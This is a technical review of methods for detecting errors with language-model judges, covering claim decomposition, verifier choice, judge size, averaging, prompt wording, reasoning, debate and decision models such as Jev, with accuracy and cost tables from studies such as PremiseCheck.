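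They measured how often this changes the verdict, using claims that GPT-4o had extracted from Bing Chat's answers with four different methods. GPT-4o also rewrote each claim to include as much context as possible, and a verifier searched for evidence on both versions and judged them. The two verdicts differed for 11.5–13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. For 6.5–8.2% of claims, the extracted claim passed and the longer version failed, which could hide an error. For 4.4–5.9%, the extracted claim failed and the longer version passed, which could cause a false alarm. Not all of these differences come from a change in meaning, since a longer claim also has more content that needs support.

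For another 7–10% of claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a John Miller who designs buildings, when the answer was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

Rewriting each claim so that it stands alone can restore lost context, but it can also add errors. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The claim "He began his wrestling career" is true, but the rewritten version gave him another wrestler's name, so the verifier rejected that version. The paper's method gives the verifier both versions and asks it to judge only the original claim, using the rewrite as context. In this example, the verifier then accepted the claim.

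Context can also reveal an error. The verifier accepted the claim that "the sitcom" starred Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected it when the context included the sitcom's name, "The Matt Payne Show".

On biographies written by 12 language models, adding context this way changed 17% of the verdicts, nearly all from false to true. Wanner and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of the older method, not with human labels, so the change could mean that the verifier rejects fewer true claims, accepts more false ones, or both.

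Some errors lie in the relationship between claims, so a pipeline that checks each claim separately can miss them, even when it sees the claim's context. Suppose a story tells how Mike's violence led Amy to leave him and later go out with John. A summary that puts the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence, although every event in the summary took place. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,303 source texts with reordered summaries like this. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a single prompt reached an AUROC of 64.2%, while checking facts one by one reached 50.5%, no better than guessing. Adding a step that compares the order of events raised the pipeline to 65.3%. This step worked because its designers knew which relationship was missing, and it won't find a lost "unless" or "because".

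*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserved truth could lose what a reader would infer from the whole text.

### Why strong verifiers lost more

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, gave an early explanation for why results on splitting text conflict. They looked at cases that a verifier judged correctly on the whole text but incorrectly after splitting. Some splits dropped a detail or a logical relationship, such as a cause or contrast. Others left vague pronouns, produced redundant fragments or changed the meaning.

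Their explanation is a trade-off. Suppose a verifier is right on a share A of whole texts and would be right on a higher share B if the split made the task easier without introducing errors. If splitting and the extra searches spoil a share E of the cases, then, leaving aside search errors on the whole text, splitting helps only when

B × (1 − E) > A

If E is 10%, a weak verifier that would otherwise improve from 60% to 75% improves only to 67.5%, while a strong one that would otherwise improve from 90% to 95% falls to 85.5%.

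The results on claims from Wikipedia fit this. Splitting the claims in the style of FActScore raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of a weak verifier from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger verifier, had already found that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost. Current models are much stronger than these, so they may gain even less from checking simpler claims, although they may also make fewer mistakes when they split a text.

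Hu and colleagues found two ways to reduce the damage from splitting a text into claims. Splitting worked best when it produced no more claims than the text had sentences. They also had a model correct errors in the list of claims before passing it to the verifier. On a set of ChatGPT answers, this correction step raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. But the same verifier had reached 65.3% without any splitting, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy lost by splitting.

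### The price of each repair

In the maths experiment, showing the problem at every step typically raised total token use by 17%. The increase was small because maths problems are short. Repeating a long document adds far more tokens.

The table shows the estimated cost of each repair for the earlier example of a 50-token comment with four claims about a 10,000-token paper, at GPT-5.4's prices without caching. The estimates assume that keeping relationships adds 20 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens of claims, that a rewritten claim takes 60 tokens, and that correcting the list takes 500 input tokens and 400 output tokens.

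| Repair | Extra cost in cents |
|---|---|
| Give each verifier the original comment as well as its claim | 0.05 |
| Tell the decomposer to keep relationships and conditions | 0.1 |
| Write a second version of each claim with its context, in the same call | 0.4 |
| Have a model correct the list of claims | 0.7 |
| Show the paper to one step that would otherwise see only a summary | 2.5 |
| Check the whole comment against the paper again at the end | 3.3 |

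Wanner and colleagues introduced their joint prompt partly to avoid the cost of writing the second versions in a separate call, which would double the number of calls. But when Metropolitansky and Larson tested the joint prompt, 11% of its claims didn't follow from the original text, compared with 1% for their own method.

The last repair in the table amounts to adding a single-prompt judge at the end of the pipeline. With GPT-5.4 as decomposer and Jev as verifier, this raises the cost from 0.54 to 3.8 cents per comment, more than the single prompt alone. *The Warrant Gap* runs its recheck in two passes, which would cost even more.

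Showing the same long source to every verifier may not help either. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved accuracy only when each sub-claim came with evidence matched to it. On two datasets, repeating all the evidence for every sub-claim was no better than not splitting. The original comment differs from a long source because it is short and shows what the claim means. Passing it along is the cheapest repair in the table. When Wanner and colleagues tried something similar, giving the verifier the original sentence as context, the share of claims it accepted rose from 33% to 42%, but a developer would need labelled examples to tell whether the extra claims were true.

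## How much accuracy does a smaller judge give up, and how can it be recovered?

A smaller model can save money whether it is the only judge or one step of a pipeline. Lail and Markham, who work for the evaluation company Composo AI, measured how much accuracy smaller judges lose. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and gets the example right only if the good answer has the highest score. With the same prompt and one score per answer, GPT-5.4 got 71.7% of the examples right, GPT-5.4 mini 64.8% and GPT-5.4 nano 52.3%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and nano was wider on the 475 examples about factual accuracy, which are the closest to error detection. GPT-5.4 got 76.4% of those right and nano 45.6%.

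Small judges can do even worse when they have nothing to compare an answer with. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether a single answer to a maths question was correct. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters caught only 2–9% of the wrong answers, depending on the branch of maths, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion, caught 57–83%. The small judge still had an overall accuracy of 52–56%, because it accepted nearly every answer and about half were correct. If a shop used a judge this weak to check 100 replies, 10 of them faulty, the judge would probably catch at most one.

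A judge's accuracy depends on more than its size. In the same test, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters caught 32–56% of the wrong answers, while the older Llama 3 with 70 billion caught 22–41%.

A smaller judge can also match a larger one when it is given a reference answer. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges the verified solution along with the answer to be judged, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5 were both right 96.3% of the time. The most accurate of the ten models was gpt-oss 120b, an open-weight model, at 97.9%. The judge then only has to decide whether two answers match, which small models can do. A developer who can supply a reference answer may therefore not need a large judge.

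### Averaging several marks

A judge may score the same answer 7 on one run and 8 on the next. Averaging several scores removes some of this noise. Lail and Markham had each model score every answer up to eight times and took the mean.

| Model | 1 mark | 2 marks | 3 marks | 8 marks | Gain from 1 to 8, in points | Cost of 8 marks (one mark from GPT-5.4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 9.8 | 5.0 |
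| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 71.4% | 19.1 | 0.4 |

Smaller models gained more accuracy from repeated marking. Two marks from mini were more accurate than one from GPT-5.4. Averaged across all categories, eight marks from nano were as accurate as one from GPT-5.4, at 40% of the cost. But on factual accuracy, nano reached 67.9% with eight marks, 8.5 percentage points below a single mark from GPT-5.4.

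Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. Answers marked from 1 to 10 often get the same mark, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. With one mark per answer, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the examples and chose a worse answer outright on only about 8%. With eight marks, ties fell to 4.5%, but outright wrong choices rose to 14%. If ties had been broken at random, with half the picks right, accuracy would have been about 82% with one mark and 84% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 9.8. They don't give tie rates for mini or nano, so it's unclear how much of the larger gains would remain after this correction.

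*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. In that study, small Qwen3 models chose the better of two answers, with no ties allowed. Taking the best of three verdicts tripled the compute but raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by only about 1 point. The study used three verdicts rather than eight, but Lail and Markham got most of their gain from the first three.

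Averaging may help a shop that checks one reply at a time much less than the table suggests, because there are no rival answers to tie with. It could still steady a score that falls near the threshold for flagging a reply. A scale with more steps is a cheaper way to separate close cases. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, such scales reduced the average error per sentence from 0.55 to 0.44 points on a 7-point scale, at no extra cost.

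Averaging eight verdicts gets relatively cheaper as the source gets longer, because the model reads the input only once. In the earlier example of a comment on a 10,000-token paper, eight 500-token verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini would cost 2.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents for one verdict from GPT-5.4. The 2.6-cent price requires a vendor that returns several outputs for one reading. Nobody knows yet whether the accuracy gain holds for long documents, since Lail and Markham's examples averaged only 576 tokens.

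### A more exact prompt

The cheapest remedy is to tell the judge what to look for. The standard RewardBench 2 prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. Lail and Markham added one sentence for each category. For maths, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The additions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with one mark from 71.7% to 74.7% and cost only a few extra input tokens. Accuracy rose by 12 points in maths and 3.3 in safety, while the changes in the other three categories were within the margin of error.

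The added sentence also worked in combination with averaging. With both, GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5%, the same as GPT-5.4 with averaging alone, at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 with both reached 85.8%, the best result in the study, at 1.3 times the cost of one mark from GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both reached 83.4%. The margins of error overlap, so Haiku may not be better than Sonnet, but there is no sign that paying more for Sonnet improved accuracy.

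*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found an even larger effect of wording on the gap between model tiers. When the judges rated reports on a vague scale from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The scale mostly measured how willing each model was to give top marks. When the prompt instead contained six specific checks written by hand, the judges passed 95.8–100% of the correct reports. The checks worked equally well as a yes-or-no list and as a paragraph, so the benefit came from their content. Judges using a list of checks generated by a model rejected nearly every correct report.

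A more detailed prompt doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt, a short one with examples, and a long one with principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Overall accuracy was 96.6%, 96.8% and 96.0% respectively. On the 47 ambiguous items, where fewer than 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, accuracy rose with each longer prompt, from 61.8% to 65.0% to 66.3%. These items made up 8% of the test but accounted for 79% of all errors. The choice of model affected accuracy on these items far more than the prompt did, with results ranging from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81% for gpt-oss 120b.

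Overall accuracy stayed nearly constant, but the mix of errors changed. In about 12,000 verdicts per prompt, the long prompt produced fewer misses than the minimal one (249 versus about 330) but roughly three times as many false alarms (226 versus 76). Where few replies are faulty, switching to the long prompt would add many false alarms and catch only a few more errors.

With a small judge, a short, concrete criterion is a safer first step than a long guide. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that more complex prompts improved only the judges with at least 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that weaker judges are more sensitive to prompt wording.

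A developer can also search for good settings automatically. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tried 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, output format and other settings. It tested all of them on 400 pairs of chat answers, the best 1,200 on more pairs, and the best 400 on 3,548 pairs. The search cost about $2,000. The table shows how often the best judge in each size class agreed with people about which answer was better or whether the two were tied.

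| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | – |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 42% | – |
| Best judge under 10 billion parameters | 45% | $0.21 |
| Best judge under 32 billion | 47% | $0.48 |
| Best judge under 72 billion | 49% | $0.48 |

The small judge gave up 4 points for less than half the price. But it was only 3 points better than a rule that just counts words, so none of these judges predicted preferences very well. The search may not have added much accuracy. On another sample of the same data, Qwen2.5 judges with a default prompt agreed with people 45% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 50% at 72 billion, about the same as the tuned judges.

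Asking for a separate score for each answer worked best for both small and large judges, and output format mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Showing the judge an example helped large models but hurt small ones. Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results also helped.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, so researchers can measure the effect of reasoning without changing the model. Jayarao and colleagues tested judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark with pairs of answers, and showed each pair in both orders. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 52% to 62% for the smallest judge, from 68% to 78% for the middle one and from 79% to 90% for the largest. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge with reasoning was therefore almost as accurate as the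 4-billion-parameter judge without it.

The next table compares reasoning with other ways to recover accuracy in the 4-billion-parameter judge. The figures are averages over the benchmark's four categories, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain judge's.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Gain in points | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | – | 1.0 |
| Best of three verdicts | 80.0% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
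| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Rubric for the category | 84.0% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Reasoning helped most with difficult chat answers, maths and code. On ordinary chat, the plain judge already got 95% right, and reasoning added 1 point. On safety, the rubric was more accurate than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because the correct verdict depends on a policy that the model can't work out by itself. Similarly, a model can't work out that a shop's 30-day refund period starts at delivery if the prompt doesn't say so.

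Even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge scored below 50% on safety and difficult chat, where guessing would get half the pairs right. It failed to give a verdict in the required format on 4–7% of these pairs. If those failures were counted as errors, its remaining verdicts were almost exactly as accurate as guessing.

The low compute figures also understate the price for anyone who pays by the token. Reading a token and writing one take roughly the same number of operations, but vendors typically charge five or six times as much for writing. If the plain judge writes almost nothing, a judge that uses 1.8 times as much compute writes about 0.8 tokens for every token it reads, and its verdict costs five to six times as much as the plain judge's. That is similar to the price of averaging eight marks on short texts. For the smallest judge, even the compute more than doubled, because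 it wrote so much about the maths and code problems.

Waiting time grows even more. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a Qwen3.5 judge with 4 billion parameters on the answer pairs in JudgeBench. With reasoning, it reached 84.0%, the same as the much larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, while a decision model of the same size took 0.7 seconds. The median verdict needed 3,319 reasoning tokens, and in 63% of cases the judge reached the limit of 4,000 and had to answer from unfinished reasoning. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, the median number of reasoning tokens would add 1.5 cents to a verdict on the 10,000-token paper, for a total of 2.5 cents, which is still less than one plain verdict from GPT-5.4.

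Other studies found no benefit from reasoning. When Bi and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3 judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the judges caught more wrong answers in some branches of maths and fewer in others. The standard prompt already asked for an evaluation before the verdict, so the judges were probably reasoning even with the setting turned off. Salinas and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first made judges worse, but they tested 2024 models with no special training in reasoning. Their judges also had to predict which chat answer people liked, a task that often has no correct solution to work out. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low reduced accuracy only from 96.5% to 96.4%, presumably because comparing an answer with a verified solution takes little reasoning.

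Reasoning therefore seems worth paying for when the judge must work something out itself and its answer doesn't already include that working. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that the benefit shrinks as judges get larger, which is one reason to save reasoning for difficult cases, an option the section on routing covers.

### Debate between small judges

Bi and colleagues also had several copies of a small model evaluate each answer together. Each copy gets a different instruction about how to reason, such as verifying every step, and gives a verdict with an explanation. Each copy then receives the others' evaluations, writes criticisms of them and can change its verdict. A majority vote determines the final verdict. The table shows the share of wrong answers caught in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability.

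| Model | One judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 28 / 49 / 54% | 53 / 79 / 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 / 24 / 36% | 54 / 81 / 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 34 / 37 / 51% | 59 / 87 / 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52 / 78 / 78% | not reported |

After a debate, the three smaller models caught about as many wrong answers as a single 32-billion-parameter model. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the overall accuracy implies that the debate still accepted about 96% or more of the correct answers, so it didn't catch more errors by flagging everything.

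The result seems to conflict with the weak gains from voting. One difference is that a judge in a debate can check an argument it didn't produce. If one copy spots a mistake, the others only have to confirm it, whereas in a plain vote they would outvote that copy. But Bi and colleagues didn't compare debate with a plain vote among the same copies, so they can't show that the discussion caused the gain.

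Debate also failed to help judges from other model families. Gemma 3 12B caught 57% of the wrong answers in number theory as a single judge and 41% after a debate. Phi-4 also got worse in number theory and algebra. Each copy in a debate needs at least two calls, so three copies need at least six, and the second call to each copy includes the other copies' evaluations. A developer would have to test whether a debate is cheaper than one call to the larger model.

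### Does splitting help small models more?

Splitting a check into parts should help small models most, because it gives them less to do at once. Earlier results partly support this. The RAND report's cheaper judges did better with one call per item on biology answers, but not on agent logs. *RubricRAG* (2026) cites RocketEval, a system that uses checklist questions to help small judges agree closely with human preferences.

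The widest comparison across model sizes comes from question answering. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, without access to any documents, on 1,433 questions that each require several facts. For example, the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital splits into three: which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. A model split the questions, and people checked every split.

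The models answered each question in three ways: directly, by answering all the sub-questions in one call, and by answering each sub-question in a separate call without seeing the original question. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions, weighted equally.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with one call | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | +10.1 | +5.5 |
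| Qwen3 8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Splitting helped every model up to 72 billion parameters but barely helped the three frontier models. Within the first group, the gain hardly depended on size, and a model with 70 billion parameters gained as much as one with 8 billion.

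Reasoning may explain the difference between the groups better than size does. GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort, so it could split a question itself before answering. The older Llama and Mistral models didn't have a reasoning step. Madhwal and colleagues didn't test this explanation by comparing the same model with and without reasoning. If it is right, a small reasoning model might also gain little from having the question split for it.

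The experiment probably overstates what a small model would gain in a real pipeline. The prompt with all the sub-questions also included worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked, so some of the gain from that prompt may come from the examples. The experiment also gave the models a correct split into sub-questions instead of having them write one. Madhwal and colleagues note that weak models often struggle to write good splits, while a 70-billion-parameter model wrote good ones in most of the cases they checked by hand.

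The gains also varied between question sets. On Bamboogle, answering the sub-questions in one call added 19–27 points for the models up to 72 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Splitting a question can help a model organise facts it has learned, but can't supply missing ones. A judge that has the policy and the order record in its prompt needs to recall fewer facts, so its gain could be larger or smaller than these.

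For models with public weights, a probe can also give a better verdict on each criterion. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe's verdicts were more accurate than the ones the small models wrote. Like a decision model, a probe doesn't need the judge to write anything, but somebody has to train it on labelled examples.

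### Disagreement as a sign of error

Splitting a question into sub-questions can help find wrong answers even where it no longer makes answers more accurate. Madhwal and colleagues had each model answer a question directly and then again through the sub-questions. They flagged the direct answer as a likely error if the two answers differed in meaning, and compared this method with asking the model whether it was sure.

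The next table shows the average AUROC over the six sets of questions, using the version with all the sub-questions in one call.

| Model | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 73% |

For a method that only flags or doesn't flag, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it leaves alone. Llama 3.3 70B did best on Bamboogle. Asking the model whether it was sure caught 37% of its wrong answers, while disagreement caught 90%. The AUROC of 91% for disagreement implies that this method flagged about 8% of the right answers.

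Madhwal and colleagues also report high F1 scores, but for the weak models these are little evidence that the method works. Qwen3 8B answered 88% of the Bamboogle questions wrongly, so flagging every answer as wrong would give an F1 of about 94%. Flagging by disagreement gave 93%. The AUROC of 82% is better evidence that disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

Looking for disagreement between a model's two answers misses errors that the model repeats. On the CRAG dataset, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking it "are you sure?" detected errors better than looking for disagreement, with an AUROC of 74% against 67%. Flagging an answer if either method flagged it raised the AUROC to 81%. Looking for disagreement also took 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, while asking "are you sure?" took 1.3 times as many.

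A developer could apply the same idea to error detection by running both a single-prompt judge and a decomposed pipeline on each reply and having a person check the replies where the verdicts differ. Madhwal and colleagues didn't test this, and it would probably work less well than it does for questions. Two mistaken attempts at a question often differ because there are many possible wrong answers, but two mistaken yes-or-no verdicts on the same reply always agree. The person would therefore not see a faulty reply that both the judge and the pipeline had passed.

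## Which step of a pipeline needs the large model?

A pipeline can use a different model for each step. To find out which step needs a large one, a developer can change the model in only one step and compare the results. Two 2026 studies did this and got different answers. In *PremiseCheck*, which checks the comments in peer reviews, a very cheap model verified claims as accurately as a frontier model. In *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which screens files for 3D printers, accuracy depended mostly on the model that gave the final verdict.

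The cheap verifier in *PremiseCheck* is a decision model, a kind of product that went on sale only in September 2026.

### Decision models

A decision model takes a text, called the state, and one or more questions with a fixed set of answers. Jev, the first to be sold this way, accepts three types of question, according to TypeSafe's *Introduction*, the vendor's documentation:

- A Choice question lists options, and Jev returns a probability for each.
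- A Score question describes the levels of a scale, and Jev returns a position on it.
- A Noul question (short for Bernoulli) is a statement, and Jev returns the probability that it is true.

Noul questions suit claim checking. For example, the state could be a shop's refund policy, and the statement could be "The policy covers kitchen appliances". Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and in isolation, so one answer can't influence another. It writes no text, and TypeSafe charges only for input.

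TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. Its founder reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an early review of the evidence, reports that the company hasn't published Jev's architecture, its training data or any results on public benchmarks. The review also cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers repeated the same requests.

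Developers soon built open versions of Jev. One of the first was Kev, which *kev* (2026) describes as a small set of trained weights added to Qwen, an open-weight language model. Kev processes the document once and handles each question without access to the others. A final layer scores the permitted answers and converts the scores to probabilities. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean forum post, reports that a public list contained 66 reproductions of Jev by 5 October. On an index of 38 benchmarks, the best open model scored 57.4 and Jev scored 57.9. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a commercial competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October.

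Special training may not be necessary. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) read the probabilities that existing language models already assign to the permitted answers, and found them better calibrated than Jev's. But these probabilities can depend on how the answers are worded and ordered, and *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tries to correct this dependence.

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration describes groups of answers, so it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) adds that calibration on one set of texts may not carry over to another. Poor calibration can be corrected without retraining the model. *Intern-Decision* (2026) rescaled the probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter model on 111 hard questions. The average gap between confidence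 and accuracy fell from 13 to 7 percentage points, while the number of right answers stayed at 82.

TypeSafe advises developers to ask Jev only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to split anything harder into several questions and combine the answers in code. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports a warning in the documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, so it is unsuitable for checking whether a customer returned a kettle within 30 days. TypeSafe's own refund example, described in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), avoids this problem by using Jev to estimate whether a customer is asking for a refund and ordinary code to check whether the customer is eligible.

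The forerunners of decision models are small models trained only for fact-checking, such as MiniCheck (2024). MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and returns only the probability that the document supports the claim. A decision model also takes the question as input, so one model can route a claim, check for support and check for contradiction.

### Keeping the paper away from the large model

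*PremiseCheck* introduces ReviewFact, a benchmark of 9,267 review comments on 217 papers. The labels come from expert judgments in three earlier datasets, which cover natural language processing (NLP), machine learning and the natural sciences. A comment is faulty if it makes a claim about the paper that the paper doesn't support. In the NLP part, 308 of 6,466 comments (4.8%) are faulty. In nearly all of the 308, the reviewer either misread the paper or complained that it lacked something it contains.

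For example, one reviewer wrote that a method was hard to reproduce because the authors had tested it only on Gopher, a model that didn't seem to be public. But the paper also reports results with OPT-6B, which is public. A single-prompt judge has to identify the comment's assumption and then find the relevant passage in a paper of about 10,000 tokens.

In the pipeline, the large model, GPT-5.5, rewrites the comment as one to six premises without reading the paper. For example, one premise could be that the paper tests the method only on Gopher. Jev then checks each premise and gives it a probability, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score. The median NLP comment has only 17 words, so the large model reads very little.

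The table shows the NLP results when each system checks one comment at a time. "Reasoning" refers to the GPT-5.5 call.

| System | Reasoning | AUROC | Cost per comment, in cents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | medium | 63.2 | 2.17 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | none | 49.3 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| Jev alone | – | 49.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Pipeline | medium | 63.0 | 1.11 | 5.1 |
| Pipeline | none | 63.1 | 0.53 | 2.8 |

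The pipeline was as accurate as GPT-5.5 alone, at 51% of the cost with reasoning and 25% without. The single GPT-5.5 prompt did no better than guessing when reasoning was off. The decomposer's task of rewriting a short comment requires less reasoning, but reasoning still made up more than half of the decomposer's cost when it was on.

These percentages probably understate the pipeline's savings when comments arrive one by one. They assume that 88% of GPT-5.5's input is read from the vendor's cache at a tenth of the usual price. If a reviewer wrote comments hours apart and the cache expired between them, the single prompt would cost about 6.1 cents and the pipeline with medium reasoning would cost 18% of that.

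An AUROC of 63 is weak, only 13 points above guessing. Comment length alone does better, at about 67, because longer comments are more often faulty. The pipeline still adds some information. When *PremiseCheck* combined its score with comment length, AUROC rose by 3.3 points to 70.2, and among comments of similar length the pipeline alone scored 60 to 64. But it is not accurate enough to reject comments without a person checking them.

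The labels may explain some of the weakness. Three annotators examined 50 NLP comments that the expert had labelled faulty but the pipeline had scored as relatively safe. For 20 of them, the annotators found the expert's label questionable or impossible to judge without the full review.

The pipeline with medium reasoning also came close to GPT-5.5 alone on the other two parts of ReviewFact, at a little under half the cost. It scored 68.7 against 66.9 on machine learning reviews and 67.5 against 67.8 on natural-science reviews. These sets contain only 46 and 65 faulty comments, so the true difference could be 8 points or more in either direction. *PremiseCheck* had fixed a margin of 3 points in advance, and it could rule out a larger loss only on the NLP reviews.

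### Swapping the verifier

The next table shows the results when other models checked the same premises from GPT-5.5. The first column of figures gives each model's AUROC when it judged whole comments by itself.

| Model | Alone | As verifier | Cost of the pipeline (GPT-5.5 alone = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 313% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.7 | 62.4 | 72% |
| Jev | 49.9 | 63.0 | 51% |
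| Kev-27B | 54.3 | 63.0 | 44% plus own hardware |
| MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 54.0 | 44% plus own hardware |

GPT-5.5 was no more accurate than Jev as a verifier, and it made the pipeline cost 3.1 times as much as the single prompt because it reread the paper for every premise. Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, also came within about one point of GPT-5.5 alone.

No verifier can fix a badly written premise, so a better verifier might have helped if the premises had been better. *PremiseCheck* tested this on 452 human-written premises, and Jev again did at least as well as GPT-5.5, with an AUROC of 83.8 against 81.2. Only 33 of the premises were false, so the difference could be chance. Both scores are far above 63. They come from machine learning reviews and aren't directly comparable with the NLP results, but they suggest that checking an explicit premise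 is much easier than checking a comment.

MiniCheck was the exception, as it was the best cheap model on whole comments but the worst verifier, because it rejected too many true premises. It gave 25.5% of the premises that didn't claim an omission a probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. The pipeline keeps only the lowest score, so each additional premise makes a low score for the comment more likely. If these rejections were independent, a comment with three such premises would get at least one low score 59% of the time with MiniCheck and 30% of the time with Jev. Using Jev for the general-knowledge premises, which MiniCheck can only compare with the paper, recovered less than 3 of the 9 lost points. A small verifier thus has to be good at accepting true claims, and testing it on whole outputs won't show whether it is.

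Averaging the scores would make a single false rejection matter less, but it lowered AUROC from 61.8 to 59.4 on premises from the machine learning reviews.

### Swapping the decomposer

With a cheap verifier, the decomposer accounts for most of the cost (86% with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning as the decomposer and Jev as the verifier). *PremiseCheck* therefore tested six other models as the decomposer, with Kev-27B as the verifier. The costs below cover only the decomposition.

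| Decomposer | AUROC alone as judge | AUROC of the pipeline | Cost (GPT-5.5 alone = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 43.9 | 65.4 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0 | 64.1 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.7 | 63.3 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 0.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49.9 | 61.1 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.6 | 57.5 | 0.4% |

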